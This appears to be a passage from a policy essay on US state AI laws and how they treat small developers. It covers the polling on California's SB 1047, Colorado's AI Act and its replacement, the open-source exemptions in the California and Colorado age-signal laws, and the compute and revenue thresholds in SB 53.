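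At most, the startup argument and a list of prominent critics together narrowed the bill's lead but did not reverse it. When asked to choose, 54% of respondents were more concerned about bad actors using AI, and 31% were more concerned about the concentration of power in large technology companies.

A later survey, conducted by neither side in the dispute, suggests that many Californians would be open to an argument about small companies. Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025), in *Carnegie California AI Survey*, questioned 1,601 adults in the summer of 2025. Sixty-eight percent expected large companies to benefit from AI, but only 35% expected small ones to. A majority also wanted to put safety before innovation. These figures are compatible with people accepting the warning that regulation will increase large companies' advantage, but also with people wanting strict rules for those companies.

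### Randomized experiments on framing

Framing is choosing which aspect of a question to put first, which can change how people answer. To measure its effect, researchers randomly assign people different texts. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a large enough difference in their answers must come from the text.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI, automation and jobs, or no statement at all. Of those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, while the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0. Presenting both sides can therefore shift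 opinion, and the balanced poll questions about SB 1047 may have slightly increased support for the bill.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) asked 2,142 Americans how likely they were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, on a scale from −100 to 100. People who read no message averaged about 42. A text about AI's energy use raised the average by 5.4 points, and one about the energy AI could save lowered it by 4.2, though the decrease was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The messages had nearly the same effect whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. Pelosi's or Musk's name could still have an effect, since voters associate politicians and famous businessmen with a party.

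Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, varied the policy instead of the message. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals with randomly combined features. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preference was weaker among respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs. None of the proposals mentioned company size, so the experiment can't show whether an exemption for startups would make regulation more popular.

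None of these experiments tested the claim that regulation hurts small developers. The messages they did test changed demand for regulation by a few points, far less than the 37-point gap between the August polls. If the startup message works like the others, a 59%-to-20% lead would shrink slightly but remain large. The message might have a larger effect as part of a bill's description, because people who have never heard of a bill have little else to base an opinion on.

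Researchers could test this directly, and fairly easily, by giving one group a neutral description of a bill, a second the same description with the startup claim, and a third the claim followed by the $100 million threshold. They would need roughly 2,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference when support is around 60%.

Other recent message tests were not about small developers either. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% of voters would ban a local data center if the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. The ban was worded identically in both cases, so the 19-point difference came from the choice of alternative. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority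 still supported regulation when the question mentioned possible harm to American competitiveness.

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious had small groups of liberals and conservatives react to scripts for and against safety rules. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) says the opposing script relied on weak arguments, such as promised gains in health, food production and the economy, and AI tutors for children. Harm to startups is not among its examples, though it was one of the opponents' main arguments in 2024.

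### How the polls reached lawmakers

The Chamber got Bold Decision's poll results into Politico's California newsletter just before the Assembly's final vote in late August. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber published the full results, including the question wording, only later that day. Early readers of the newsletter could see that a plurality of respondents opposed the bill, but not what the pollster had told respondents about it. Politico mentioned that other polls disagreed. Both houses of the legislature then passed the bill easily.

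Supporters benefited from incomplete reporting too. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Fortune (2024) wrote that "a YouGov poll" had found nearly 80% support among voters nationally. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) shows that one of the bill's co-sponsors commissioned the poll.

Legislators knew that AI regulation was popular. In August 2024 Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had four AI bills of her own that year, told KQED that protection from AI's risks was "polling at astronomical rates". The newsletter AI Political Pulse predicted that Andreessen Horowitz and its allies would eventually lose the fight over SB 1047 because voters wanted regulation.

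But the startup argument changed the bill even though the bill was popular. Its greatest effect on the text came on 5 June, when Wiener added the $100 million floor. A poll for one of the co-sponsors had found 77% support in May, and the AI Policy Institute's first poll on the bill came a month after the change. Wiener was answering letters and questions from founders and researchers, who did not need to turn the public against the bill first.

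An AI Policy Institute poll in early August found that 56% of respondents wanted to keep the bill's proposed Frontier Model Division and 16% wanted to remove it. Only 17% agreed with Anthropic that companies should be liable only after a catastrophe, while 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm. Within two weeks, Wiener had gone against both majorities by dropping the division and narrowing the attorney general's power to act before any harm.

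### Why a popular bill could lose

Politico's account of the veto, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024), describes Newsom's close ties to the tech industry, which supplies much of the state's tax revenue, and hardly mentions public opinion. Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, opposed the bill. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said that angering tech donors was "a scary thing" for someone considering a run for president. Democrats in Congress gave Newsom political cover. Roll Call reported that Zoe Lofgren wrote to him that the bill had "very little public safety benefit".

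The bill's supporters put more emphasis on political donations. The American Prospect calculated that Lofgren and two other Silicon Valley representatives who signed the congressional letter against the bill had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, their investors and other software firms, including donations from employees. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, noted that Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. These figures show that opponents had access, but not that donations changed anyone's position. Politicians who represent Silicon Valley have other reasons to listen to its largest employers, and Newsom had resisted strict technology rules before. The bill's supporters were also organised, and included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Musk.

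Low public attention probably helped the bill's opponents. Newsom risked little by disappointing voters who favoured the bill but would not base their vote on it, while investors who cared intensely could help or hurt his next campaign. In the July poll, 47% of Californians said their state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. The AI Policy Institute acknowledged at the time that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues. Even people who say they will act often don't, as in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, where almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition about AI and automation but only about 3% signed one. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made participants slightly less willing to sign.

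This also limits what we can learn from the veto about the startup argument. Newsom did not use that argument in his veto message, and organised opposition could have defeated the bill with a different one. In an interview that September, he spoke about California's competitiveness, which concerns Google and Meta at least as much as small companies.

Voters now pay more attention to AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Some evidence also suggests that a candidate's position on AI can affect their support. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and randomly varied the party and AI policy of a hypothetical candidate.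 Candidates gained support when they favoured making AI companies liable for harming children. In the six states studied most closely, candidates did worse if they wanted to limit state regulation of AI. Toscano and Stone, whose institute has campaigned against such limits, warn that people are poor judges of whether an issue would change their vote.

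## Two laws that did reach small developers: Colorado's AI Act and California's age-signal law

Startups that opposed SB 1047 mostly worried about companies that its final text did not regulate. Two other state laws did apply to small developers. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 regulated companies that make or use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which is not an AI law, required operating systems to send apps a user's age range, and its wording covered volunteers who maintain free software. Both states' legislatures rewrote these laws before they took effect.

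### What Colorado's 2024 act required

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, those used in decisions about jobs, health care, education, housing and other necessities. It defined companies that built these systems as developers and those that used them to make decisions as deployers. The definition of high-risk did not depend on training compute, so a small program that scored loan applications could count.

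Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by an AI system on grounds such as race or disability. According to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law would presume reasonable care if a developer followed certain steps, including giving deployers a statement about the system.

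Deployers had more duties: they had to run a risk-management programme, write impact assessments and describe their systems on their websites. Foley & Lardner's *Colorado Passes New AI Law to Protect Consumer Interactions* adds that they had to let people correct wrong data and appeal to a human where technically feasible, and report any discrimination to the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

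The relief for small businesses was narrow. According to the National Law Review, a deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and the website notices, but only if it did not train the system on its own data. A 20-person lender that fine-tuned a model on its past loans would have lost the exemption. Developers had no equivalent relief, so a ten-person startup selling recruitment software had the same duties as the largest vendor.

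### Objections, delays and a replacement

Before the legislature passed the bill, a group of smaller AI developers wrote that it would "impose untenable burdens on Colorado's businesses, particularly startups", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also told Governor Jared Polis that the bill could keep small businesses from using AI tools that help them compete with bigger rivals. The Chamber represents large companies too, but the bill's text supported its warning.

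Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". He told legislators that he worried about its effect on the industry and about a patchwork of state rules (The Colorado Sun, 2024). He also hoped that companies and others would "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024).

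That took two years. In 2025 legislators considered SB 318, which would have exempted businesses with less than $10 million in investment and $5 million in revenue. Under that wording, a startup that had raised $12 million and sold nothing would apparently still have been covered. According to the Reason Foundation, the bill would also have excluded low-risk tools such as spellcheckers. Legislators shelved it in May 2025 and later postponed the act to 30 June 2026.

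xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and one of the few that train frontier models, then challenged the law in federal court. Attorney General Phil Weiser promised not to enforce the original law that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original act was due to take effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the changes to a bipartisan legislative committee's report.

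The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that processes personal data and produces output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision. It applies only if the output materially influences an important decision, so the law doesn't cover clerical uses.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Reasonable care against discrimination; information for deployers | Information for deployers |
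| Deployers | Risk programme, impact assessments, notices, correction, appeal | Records, notices, explanation of bad outcomes, correction, human review |
| Relief for small firms | Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees, from some duties | None based on size |
| Status in December 2026 | Never took effect | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

After two years of complaints on behalf of small businesses, Colorado ended up with no exemption based on company size. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts this with California's rules on similar technology, which take effect the same day. Those rules exempt companies with less than about $28 million in annual revenue, unless they process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

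Colorado's legislators instead reduced the duties for everyone, and some of the duties they removed, such as impact assessments, were especially hard on small firms. An impact assessment is mostly a fixed cost, while the cost of human review grows with the number of people who ask for it. If 5% of rejected job applicants ask and each review takes half an hour, an employer that rejects 40 applicants a year spends one hour on reviews, and one that rejects 40,000 spends 1,000 hours. Some fixed costs remain, because both employers must learn the law and set up a process, and a startup that sells the software must still document it.

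The replacement law also limits the liability of developers and deployers. If an automated decision leads to a state discrimination case, they share liability according to fault, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as intended, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). Until 2030, companies also get 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

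Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules in August 2026 and revised them in October. The U.S. Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objected that the final rules would arrive shortly before companies had to follow them, and asked for another twelve months. The attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but that promise is not binding. The Chamber also complained that the office had published no estimate of compliance costs, which is a fair criticism because legislators rewrote the law largely because of its burden. Consumer groups including EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked for stronger rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the xAI lawsuit could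 still delay the law.

### Why an age signal suits Apple and not a Linux project

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, grew out of concern for children's safety online. Assembly member Buffy Wicks wrote it, and Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025. From January 2027, companies that provide operating systems, the software that runs a phone or computer, must ask for the user's age during account setup. They must then tell apps which of four age groups the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. App developers must request this signal and treat it as knowledge of the user's age, so they can no longer claim not to know that children use their apps.

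Apple and Microsoft can do this fairly easily because they already have central user accounts, paid engineers and control over the software they ship. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, points out that many versions of Linux, a free operating system, have none of these. Volunteers or small non-profits maintain them, and the username a person creates when installing Linux may never leave the machine. Anyone may also copy the code, delete the age question and pass the result on, so even a project that complied could not make the signal reliable.

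The original definition of an operating system provider covered any person or entity that "develops, licenses, or controls" the software, which could include an unpaid programmer. Fines ran up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. At the lower rate, a project with 400 affected children in California could in theory have owed $1 million. The act excused providers who sent a wrong age signal despite a good-faith effort to comply, but that would not have helped a project that never built the feature.

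### How open-source groups changed two states' laws

When Newsom signed AB 1043, he asked for amendments concerning streaming services and video games. *AB 1856* (2026), an April analysis of Wicks's follow-up bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, discusses objections from the film studios' association and a technology trade group. The bill did not yet exempt open-source software, but it limited the duty to operating systems with an account setup feature. That limit would have helped some projects, though it might not have helped those whose installer asks for a username.

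In May, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, published a joint statement with three other non-profits. *Open Source Organizations Weigh in on Age Attestation* (2026) argues that such laws could shut down small projects by making compliance too complex for all but large vendors. The groups added that 98% of codebases contain open-source code, so damage to these projects would also harm companies that depend on them.

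Experience in Brazil made the warning more credible. A child-safety law there became enforceable in March 2026, and some open-source projects restricted access for Brazilian users before anyone had fined them, because they could not tell whether the law covered them. GitHub's *Why age assurance laws matter for developers* reports this and adds that the regulator's draft guidance pointed towards lighter treatment for free software. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, had its own interest in the definitions, because a broad definition of an app store could include it.

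Progress toward an exemption came first in Colorado, which was considering a similar age-signal bill, SB 26-051. Carl Richell, who runs the Linux computer maker System76, worked on the exemption with Senator Matt Ball, one of the bill's sponsors. In System76's *Colorado and California Exempt Open Source from Age Attestation*, Richell describes a plan to set an example in Colorado that would influence California, and says allies shared wording with lobbyists in California.

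Sixteen people speaking only for themselves opposed the bill at a Colorado House committee hearing on 23 April, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-051* (2026). Richell testified in support on behalf of the open-source community. The committee adopted the sponsors' amendments without objection and then approved the bill 7 to 6. Polis signed it in June, and it takes effect in July 2028.

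California followed in August. AB 1856 passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 69–0, CyberInsider reported, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), people who distribute "an operating system or application" under a licence that allows copying, redistribution and modification no longer count as operating system providers. The text also excludes software components not offered to consumers as stand-alone apps, so contributing a component does not make a programmer responsible for the whole product.

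California's exemption covers operating system providers but not app developers, so a volunteer who offers a free, open-source app through Apple's store must still request the age signal. Colorado exempts both. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-051* (2026) also excludes code repositories from its definition of an app store, while California's definition could still include them. Colorado is stricter in one respect, because the provider may not block users from installing modified versions, as a phone maker might do even with open-source software.

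### How the complaint spreads to frontier rules

Colorado's AI Act would have applied to any lender, landlord, employer, insurer or clinic that used AI for the decisions it listed, and to the companies that sold them the software. One letter against it, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), came from organisations representing thousands of Colorado companies. A law that applied only to models above a high compute threshold would cover far fewer developers. Epoch AI's 2025 list of developers with models above 10^25 FLOP had twelve names worldwide. A startup can fall under a use-based law like Colorado's with its first customer, but it might never come near a frontier threshold.

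Polis signed Colorado's act three days before Scott Wiener published his open letter promising that SB 1047 would not affect garage startups. A founder who had just read that a state AI law covered ten-person companies had some reason to doubt him. The term "developer" added to the confusion, because it could mean a startup selling recruitment software under Colorado's act, but under SB 1047's later versions it meant someone who had spent $100 million training a model or a large sum modifying one.

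Political remedies can also affect both kinds of regulation at once. The Reason Foundation reports that Polis later supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. A moratorium that covered every state AI law would block a safety-plan requirement for Google as well as the paperwork for a small lender, though the lender's costs are no argument against the safety-plan requirement. An organisation that opposes both kinds of regulation benefits from discussing them together, because its best examples come from the use-based laws.

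Some of the suspicion is still justified. Slater observes that legislators often assume one company develops a product and controls both its distribution and what happens afterwards. AB 1043 applied that assumption to operating systems, and SB 1047's early shutdown clause had a similar flaw. Open-source developers who had seen the flaw in one bill were right to check for it in the other. But they would have learned little about SB 1047's scope from Colorado's law, because the two used entirely different triggers.

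### Exempting firms, licences or people without control

A size exemption is the simplest remedy and the easiest for a founder to check, but a small firm's product can harm people as much as a large one's. For example, a 15-person startup that sells tenant-screening software to 300 landlords may score more applicants than the largest landlord in the state, and its errors can lead to people being wrongly refused a flat. California's 100,000-person test partly addresses this problem by counting the people whose data a company handles as well as the company's income. The objection is weaker for rules on frontier models, as long as the most dangerous abilities require an expensive training run.

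An exemption based on the licence protects volunteers whatever the size of their project, but it can also protect large companies. Novaknown's *California's 'Linux Exemption' May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) notes that AB 1856 exempts an entity that distributes any qualifying system or application. Microsoft or Google might therefore try to claim the exemption; Microsoft publishes the code of a popular programming tool under such a licence. A court would probably resist exempting the main companies the law was written to regulate, but the drafters could have avoided the question by exempting the software instead of its distributor. Colorado's wording has the same defect. Tom's Hardware raised another hard case, Valve's SteamOS, which is based on Linux but comes with a proprietary game store.

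The exemption also has a drawback for children. A child can install a proprietary chat app on an open-source operating system, and the app may then receive no age signal. Richell argues that a signal would bring no benefit because open-source software does not profile children or use addictive designs. That may hold for the operating system, but it does not cover proprietary apps installed on it.

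Slater recommends matching duties to what each person or company actually knows and controls, and says that being "open" should not be enough for an exemption. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, takes a similar approach by largely excluding free software supplied outside commercial activity and setting lighter duties for organisations that look after open-source projects. Colorado's rule on dividing liability by fault also fits this principle.

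Such duties are harder to write than a revenue threshold, and a company might avoid learning about its product's effects so that fewer of them apply. Legislators can limit this by requiring tests the company can run, whether or not it wants the results. The tenant-screening startup would have to test its scores for discrimination, because it built the system and can change it, but a volunteer who maintains one component of the software would not. The startup would still pay proportionately more than a large competitor, but the state could offset this with standard forms or a subsidised testing service.

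## California's SB 53 and the $500 million revenue line

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires developers of the largest models to publish information about those models and report serious accidents. Its more demanding duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas SB 1047 had no revenue threshold. New York and Illinois later passed similar laws.

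### The working group's advice on thresholds

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. In their final report of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check what they disclose.

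The group was wary of judging developers by size. It considered training compute the best available measure of what a model costs to develop, but thought most rules should combine it with another measure. It also wanted legislators to be able to change thresholds and replace measures that stopped working.

California's legislators took the advice to combine measures and chose company size as the second one. They measured size by revenue, which avoids part of the group's objection, since OpenAI and Anthropic had few employees but large sales.

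### How the bill changed in 2025

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a modest bill about whistleblowers and public computing. On 9 July he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding it into a transparency requirement for "the largest AI companies". At that point the bill defined a large developer by compute alone, as anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a startup with no sales could have qualified.

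A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". It also proposed yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop.

*Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions Wiener had made to opponents by early September. He raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. He also removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, and only the legislature can make them. This gives founders less reason to fear that officials will quietly lower the threshold.

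One September amendment increased the burden on some small developers, although the committee listed it among the concessions. Under the July text, a developer below the revenue threshold would have had no duties. The September text gave a short list of duties to every developer above 10^26 FLOP, even one with $50 million in revenue.

SB 53 also creates no liability for harm and gives victims no new claim. The state can fine a large company for failing to publish a document, report an incident, tell the truth or follow its own safety plan. The final version of SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue a developer whose carelessness contributed to a catastrophe. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the state had traded away safety and liability provisions after tech industry lobbying.

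SB 53 also leaves out the shutdown requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In July the committee still wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the enacted law omits even that. These deletions probably mattered more than the revenue threshold to people who build on open-weight models, because many of them relied on Meta's models and no plausible size test would have exempted Meta.

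Wiener kept CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, from the earlier bill. It would give researchers and startups computing power they could not otherwise afford. But the law only requires a 14-member consortium to design the cluster and report by January 2027. Unlike the exemption for small companies, which needed no budget, even this provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

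### Which duties fall on whom

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers have duties concerning "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

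| Duty | Above 10^26 FLOP only | Above both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, nor about following its own safety plan |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes, and run an anonymous internal channel |
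| Publish and follow a safety plan, reviewed yearly | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, usually every three months |
| Fines under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish some basic facts when they release a model: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Most developers publish nearly all of this anyway, and an engineer could write the rest in an afternoon. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, which helps developers of open-weight models because they may never learn what happened to a downloaded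 copy.

The clause on fines names only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that ignored its duties would apparently face no fine under the act. An employee could still sue it for retaliation, and the attorney general might try to use California's general law against unlawful business practices.

### Three developers under the law

Suppose a startup takes an open model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it on legal documents with 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $139,000 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The result is a frontier model, because the act counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. But the startup is not a frontier developer, a term the act reserves for a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The startup used a thousandth of that amount, so it has no obligations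 under the act, and would have none even with $600 million in revenue.

The act could be clearer about whether compute that someone else used in the original training run counts toward the startup's total. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to its definition of a frontier model, which includes that run, so a cautious lawyer might think it counts. That reading is hard to defend because the developer definition refers to compute the person has used, but one more sentence in the act could have ruled it out.

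Suppose a lab has raised $5 billion from investors, earns $20 million a year, and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, at a computing cost of about $417 million. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have only the lighter duties and wouldn't have to write a safety plan. If it never released the model, it wouldn't even have to publish the basic facts, because that duty begins with release. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, is somewhat like this lab. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and had no product to sell.

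A third company trains the same model and had $600 million in revenue last year, so all the duties apply to it. Five employees working only on compliance, at $300,000 each, would cost $1.5 million, or 0.25% of revenue. The largest fine for one violation would be 0.17% of revenue. Costs of that size might be a nuisance, but they probably wouldn't stop the company from competing with Google.

### Andreessen Horowitz's case for a revenue test

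Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a revenue threshold before SB 53 contained one. Guido Appenzeller, who invests in AI companies for the firm, and Matt Perault, who runs its AI policy work, made the case in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025). They wrote that lawmakers often asked the firm how to exempt startups, and answered that measures of how a developer builds a model can't separate small companies from large ones, because both are trying to build good models.

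Their technical argument starts from the fact that several companies may train one model in turn. One may do the first and largest stage of training, a second may fine-tune the result on selected examples, and a third may improve it further by rewarding good answers. Developers also merge models, or distill them by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. A startup that builds on somebody else's model often can't find out what the earlier stages cost, so if the law counts those stages, it can't tell whether it has passed the threshold.

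Their example was a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about a million worked solutions from DeepSeek's own R1. They estimated that the final training run cost under $1,000. That is roughly right, since the usual formula gives about $580 if each solution was 1,000 tokens long and $2,900 if each was 5,000. When they included all the research by DeepSeek and Meta behind the model, their estimate was closer to $1 billion. A $100 million cost threshold would therefore exempt or cover the model depending on whose spending the law counted.

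This is a good argument against a vague law. A legislature can answer it by specifying whose compute counts, as California did in SB 53. The fine-tuning startup doesn't need to know how much compute the original training run used, because only its own compute counts.

SB 1047's $100 million threshold counted only the cost of training. Appenzeller and Perault's second argument was that this threshold would catch small developers, because they estimated that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run. But if their estimate is right, a company that spends $100 million on a final run may have spent about $1 billion in total, and few people would call a company with that budget small.

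They also argued that any compute threshold goes out of date. In a later a16z conversation, *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller called such a number "a time bomb" and said that chips had become 1,000 times faster in ten years. That comparison overstates the trend, because the newer figure is for less precise arithmetic. One chip of the kind assumed earlier would now need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. If chips became 1,000 times faster again, one would need about eight years and 32 could finish in three months, so he has a point over a decade. Inflation erodes a revenue threshold far more slowly. At 3% a year, $500 million would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years.

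The strongest reason for using revenue is that a company with large sales can pay for compliance out of income, and it already has customers, contracts and probably lawyers. Appenzeller described his firm's typical AI startup as a few people with computer science doctorates who spend much of their investors' money on chips and have no idea how to write an impact report.

As possible models for deciding which companies count as large, Appenzeller and Perault mentioned a $550 billion cutoff from a congressional bill on online platforms and a $100 billion revenue threshold from Texas. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have reached either figure in 2025, so a law using either threshold would have exempted two of the leading frontier developers along with startups.

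### The complaint about fast-growing companies

After Newsom signed SB 53, Appenzeller and Perault still preferred a revenue threshold to one based on compute or cost, but they objected that a very young company can reach $500 million. Appenzeller said that one company with only tens of employees had reached an annual revenue rate of $500 million about 15 months after it began selling its product. Perault said that the law would put that company in the same category as Google, which has more than 100,000 employees.

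SB 53 applies to a company with more than $500 million in revenue only if the company has also trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Many fast-growing AI companies sell products built on other developers' models, so the law doesn't apply to them at any level of revenue.

A growing company's annual rate is also higher than its revenue over the past year, because companies usually calculate the rate by multiplying the latest month's sales by twelve. If this company's rate rose steadily from zero to $500 million over 15 months, it took in about $300 million during the last twelve. Since the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, the company would probably have another year or so to prepare.

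The remaining complaint is about a company with few staff, large sales and its own frontier model. Perault acknowledged that policymakers would expect a company with $500 million in revenue to have a general counsel among its tens of employees, and he called that fair. He still thought such a company would cope less well than Google, which is surely true. But it would also have trained one of the most powerful models in the world, and having a small staff would not make that model any safer.

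Both men would rather legislators regulate harmful uses of AI than pass frontier laws. Perault said that rules on harmful uses mostly wouldn't need exemptions for small companies. Colorado's experience suggests otherwise, because its 2024 act regulated uses, and complaints about its effect on small businesses had more basis than similar complaints about SB 1047's final text. Perault may have had in mind only general laws, such as consumer protection laws, which small companies already have to obey.

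### Powerful labs with few sales

People who worry more about dangerous models than about startups dislike revenue tests for a different reason. A lab with $5 billion from investors and $20 million in sales could have the world's most capable model, yet California would require less of it than of a company with a weaker model and higher sales. Some of the gravest dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, don't depend on sales.

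A threshold based on research spending would cover that lab. Ball and Ramakrishnan gave the example of $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If as much as 90% of the cost comes before the final run, as Appenzeller and Perault estimated, the lab could have spent more than $3 billion before its $417 million run. Spread over two or three years, that spending would easily pass the threshold. The firm's own estimate is therefore a good reason to think that revenue is a poor measure of how serious a lab is.

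But spending is harder to verify than revenue, which accountants and tax authorities already check. A company has some freedom to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research, and a cloud company may invest in a lab by giving it free computing. Investors would also object that a spending test punishes a startup for raising money before it has income to pay lawyers, though a lab that spends $1 billion a year can afford them.

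DeepSeek often comes up in this argument as a small organisation with an influential model, but a spending test wouldn't necessarily have changed whether the law covered it. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a thirtieth of California's threshold, so the compute test alone would have exempted DeepSeek whatever it earned or spent.

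California's rules for labs below the $500 million revenue line are a compromise. These labs must report critical incidents and can't punish safety staff for speaking up, so the state should at least hear of some disasters, but they don't have to explain beforehand how they plan to prevent them. The legislature wrote in the act that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that it might then need to legislate again. That gives safety advocates some reassurance, but it also means startups can't count on keeping the lighter rules.

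A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that developers will train with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. The act counts the revenue of all affiliates together, so a company can't get under the revenue line by splitting into subsidiaries. A lab could still let an independent partner sell its model and collect only a fee from the partner. With compliance costs as low as those in the third example, though, a lab would have little reason to give up much income to avoid them.

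### What Anthropic and OpenAI told California

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, days after Wiener raised the revenue threshold. It said it would have preferred a federal law, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Congress acted. It praised the bill for exempting smaller companies, which it thought were less likely to build powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens. It also called the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP an acceptable starting point, but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

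Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill, since by the company's own account it would require what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition might push developers to disclose less. That is a plausible public reason to support the bill and also a commercial one, because a company that already publishes safety plans gains when its large rivals have to. The gain would come at the expense of companies like OpenAI and Google rather than startups. A few weeks later, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, still accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

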